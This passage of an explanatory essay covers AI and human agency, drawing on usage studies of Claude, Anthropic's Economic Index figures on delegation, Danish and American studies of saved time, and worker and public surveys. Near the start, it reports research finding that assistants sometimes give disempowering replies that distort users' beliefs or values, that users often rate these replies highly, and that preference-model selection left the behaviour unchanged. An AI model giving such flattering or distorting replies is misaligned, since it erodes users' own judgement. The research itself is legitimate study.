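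Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise. But the share went up over several months, not all at once, so the new models cannot be the whole explanation. Conversations on risky subjects became more common, but the share also rose within those subjects. People may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, and the people who leave ratings may also have changed. If better models made fewer plain mistakes, fewer users would have complained about them, and troubling personal conversations would have made up more of the remaining complaints. The data cannot separate these explanations.

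Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions, and to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, often with regret. These ratings do not prove that users liked the risky part of a conversation, since they rated the whole conversation and never saw a more cautious version.

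Still, the ratings matter for how companies train assistants. A common method trains an assistant to give the answers that a *preference model* predicts people would favour. With Claude's help, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test conversations that invited a disempowering reply. They generated up to 32 replies to each and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose the best. Choosing from more replies did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. A company that relied on this preference model would therefore have left the behaviour roughly unchanged.

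### From private conversations to institutions

*Who's in Charge?* shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose influence as AI replaces them step by step. Sharma and colleagues connect the two papers through an intermediate stage, in which people compete with teams of people and AI before they have to compete with AI systems that work alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their output does not reflect the values of the people in them, more and more important work will drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

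For example, the town's council might keep all its planners but judge them by how many plans they finish. Planners who accept an AI system's judgement about which streets matter will finish more plans than colleagues who think it through. In time, the careful planners will leave or start accepting the AI system's judgement too, and the town's plans will follow the AI system's priorities even though humans still sign them.

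The study does not test this argument, and its findings support only part of it. They show that some people let an assistant make value judgements for them and may like it. But the rates were highest in personal matters and lowest in technical work, whereas the argument depends on economically and culturally important work. The sample also did not cover the work that businesses automate by building Claude into their own software. To test the argument, researchers would need to compare the decisions of teams that use AI with those of similar teams that do not, and ask team members which decisions they stand by.

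### Who directs the work

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, sorts conversations by how the person and Claude share the work. In *automation*, the person hands Claude a task, such as translating a document, and gives little further input. In *augmentation*, the person works through the task with Claude, learns from it or has it check something. Anthropic's page on the index describes the choice as one between delegating and collaborating.

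Anthropic's January report (2026) gives figures for three months of 2025 on Claude.ai, its consumer service. The last column shows "directive" conversations, the most hands-off kind of automation.

| Month | Automation | Augmentation | Directive conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 32% |

Delegation overtook collaboration in August, then fell, but remained above its starting level. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, puts collaboration, or "augmentation", at 53% in February 2026. The consumer figures therefore don't show a steady rise in delegation.

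Studies of chatbot conversations may miss the people who delegate most. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) found that coding was moving from Claude.ai, where people tended to collaborate, to more automated use elsewhere. Firms can use Claude through an API, which lets their own software send it work. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business API use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. The API share had fallen sharply by February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the drop to a change in how workflows were classified, so it may not mean that firms were delegating less.

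In the latest index report, from June, Anthropic (2026) explains that chat transcripts no longer capture much of what people do with Claude, because many sessions are now long tasks that Claude carries out by itself. The report uses another measure of delegation, rating how much each conversation leaves Claude to decide from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Sessions in Claude Code, a tool built mainly for programmers, scored 0.37 points higher on average than ordinary chats and sessions in Cowork, a product for longer office tasks.

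About two-thirds of this gap arose because people delegated more when doing the same kind of task. For example, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human request. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model, so product design may affect how much people decide for themselves more than the model's ability does.

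More valuable work sometimes involved more human effort. Anthropic compared tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with tasks from the worst-paid third. On the better-paid tasks, Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. In the March data, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were also less likely than newer users to give Claude a task and leave it alone. They may have learned that collaboration works better, or people disappointed by Claude may have stopped using it and dropped out of the figures.

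None of these measures reliably shows who controls the result. HR Dive reports Anthropic's caveat that someone may ask Claude for a whole memo, which counts as automation, and then rewrite it after the conversation ends. A clerk who asks for a translation may still make every decision she cares about, whereas a man who spends fifty rounds asking Claude what to text his girlfriend may leave all those decisions to Claude. Augmentation is also different from complementing human work in the economist's sense, since an office with a fixed amount of work may need fewer clerks when each does more.

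Anthropic's own AI research and development is a more extreme case of delegation. In September 2026, the company announced an index of how far AI had automated this work. According to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*, Claude led less than 1% of it in February and 26% in August. "Leading" means doing the work from start to finish under human supervision. AI led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work.

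Anthropic measured this on its own staff and product, and it has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable. The figure also does not measure how closely people supervised the work. A researcher who picks the question, reads the results and can cancel the project keeps much more control than one who approves a finished report, but Claude could count as leading in both cases.

### Where the saved time goes

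If AI saves workers time, they could go home earlier, do the same work with more care, or take on more. For their 2025 paper *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied this in Denmark. In late 2023 and 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations that AI chatbots were likely to affect, including teaching, accounting and journalism, and then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

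Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly an hour in a standard 37-hour Danish week. Most of those who saved time said they spent it on other work tasks, and fewer than one in ten said they took more breaks or leisure time. Chatbots also created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some who did not use chatbots themselves, such as teachers who now had to check whether pupils had written their own homework. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

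*AI and the Extended Workday*, a 2025 working paper by Wei Jiang and colleagues, uses diaries from 2004 to 2023 in which Americans recorded how they spent a day. It found that people in occupations more exposed to AI came to have longer working hours and less leisure than others. The pattern was stronger where AI made workers easier to monitor, and where competition left them little bargaining power to keep the gains from AI.

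The two studies can both be right. Time diaries can include work that payroll records may miss, such as an hour of email at home. Danish workers also have strong unions, and the American results suggest that bargaining power affects who keeps the saved time, much as it did when working hours fell a century ago. But the American study records only people's occupations, not whether they used AI, and office jobs changed in other ways after the pandemic. Its evidence that AI lengthened the workday is therefore weaker than the Danish evidence that chatbots did not shorten it.

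Both studies mostly predate AI agents that can work for hours. Two studies from 2026 are closer to current use, though each covers a single technology company. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye followed an American firm of about 200 people for eight months and reported their results in the *Harvard Business Review* in February. Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more of the day, often without being asked.

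Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied the other company, Anthropic, from the inside in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they adopted AI tools. By August, the agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Human attention then became scarce. Even outside technical jobs, an employee who read everything their agents wrote would have spent half the working week reading.

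Employees responded by doing what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", such as monitoring agents and building tools to track them. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to reply. Managers also doubled the number of changes they made to the company's code.

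The clearest effect in these studies is that people did more tasks. There was little sign of extra leisure, and the American diaries suggest people had less. It is harder to say whether workers gained discretion. A manager who can now write code has more choice over what to do, and the employees in Ranganathan and Ye's study took on extra work partly because they could. But an employee with six agents waiting for answers may have to arrange the day around their questions. None of the four studies directly measured whether workers had more say over their goals, pace or hours.

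The waiting agents also show that Anthropic still needs its staff, since much of the work would stop if people stopped answering. That gives staff leverage, but fewer kinds of worker may have it. Business Today reports that junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, and Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers had begun to put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise.

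### What workers want to hand over

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, a 2025 study from Stanford University, Yijia Shao and colleagues surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about automating 844 tasks that the workers did themselves. Before answering, workers considered whether automation might make them lose their job or something they enjoyed. They still favoured automating 46% of the tasks, most commonly to free time for more valuable work.

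The workers also rated how much human involvement they wanted on a five-point scale. At the lowest level, AI does the task entirely by itself; at the middle, the person and the AI are equal partners; and at the highest, the AI cannot proceed without continuous human involvement. Equal partnership was the most commonly preferred level in 45% of the occupations. For almost half the tasks, workers wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought technically necessary.

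This last gap matters for agency because it separates what people want from what machines can do. An accountant may want to keep the final conversation with a client even if an AI system could handle it well, but her employer may consider only whether the system can. Workers who answer a survey also don't have to pay for their preferences, whereas a firm would if partnership took twice as long as automation.

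Anthropic asked its users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years. It linked the answers of about 9,700 people to records of how they used Claude. Over half hoped for some form of meaningful work alongside AI. Just over half hoped that AI would take over tedious work and leave them more free time. About a third hoped that everybody would share the gains.

In the same survey, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about how AI would affect their jobs over the next year. This held for all six aspects the survey covered, including pay, job security and autonomy. They were also as likely as others to report that they learned more with AI. But they may already have been enthusiastic about AI, and their reports of learning may be wrong, since pupils in the Turkish trial did not notice that they had learned less. The respondents were also far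 from typical, as about 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women.

### What the public wants to control

In 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts for its 2025 report *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. It found that 55% of the public and 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. The experts' answers suggest that this wish does not come only from unfamiliarity with the technology.

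Pew also found that more than half of both the public and the experts were more worried that the United States government would regulate AI too little than too much. Most of the public, and a smaller majority of the experts, had little or no confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. Both groups tended to want some collective control over AI but to doubt that the government, the institution most able to exercise it, would do so effectively.

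### When wishes and use disagree

People's use of AI roughly resembles what they say they want, but mostly by coincidence. About half of the conversations on Claude.ai are collaborative, and equal partnership is the most popular arrangement in Shao and colleagues' survey. But the Claude.ai figure counts conversations among people around the world who chose to use Claude, while the survey figure counts occupations in the United States. Shao and colleagues also found that the ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only about 1% of Claude use in early data, so the people most eager to hand over their work were often not the ones doing so.

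The mismatch is clearer for free time. Many Claude users hope that AI will give them more of it, but workers in the Danish study mostly spent the time they saved on more work. Some may have preferred to, since finishing a neglected project can be more satisfying than leaving early. Others may have had no choice. If the depot's dispatcher finishes her rota an hour early but has to stay until five, she will probably find something else to do, and we can't tell from a record of her day whether she would rather have gone home.

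Trusting what people do over what they say does not settle such disagreements. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved of many conversations that could have led them to act against their own values. People may like an answer and later regret it. Surveys are imperfect too, because respondents can ask for more control without making the effort to use it. Someone who wants control over every AI decision in her life might switch off the notices about them after a week. Researchers could learn more by asking people what they want, recording what they do, and asking the same people some months later which decisions they would take back.

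Even that would show little about collective influence. Everyone in the town could use AI collaboratively, keep their own values and report feeling in control while the company went on closing footbridges. Logs of exchanges between users and assistants do not show whether the council obeys a contract, who can change the plan, or whether a firm still needs the user's work. The surveys measure what people want or expect, but a majority can want stricter rules for years without getting them.

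Usage records also leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it. They don't include a graduate whom a firm would have hired as a junior programmer two years ago, or a resident whose benefit claim an AI system has refused. The firm's records might show more collaboration, better work and higher satisfaction among its remaining staff every year, even as fewer people were able to bargain with the firm.
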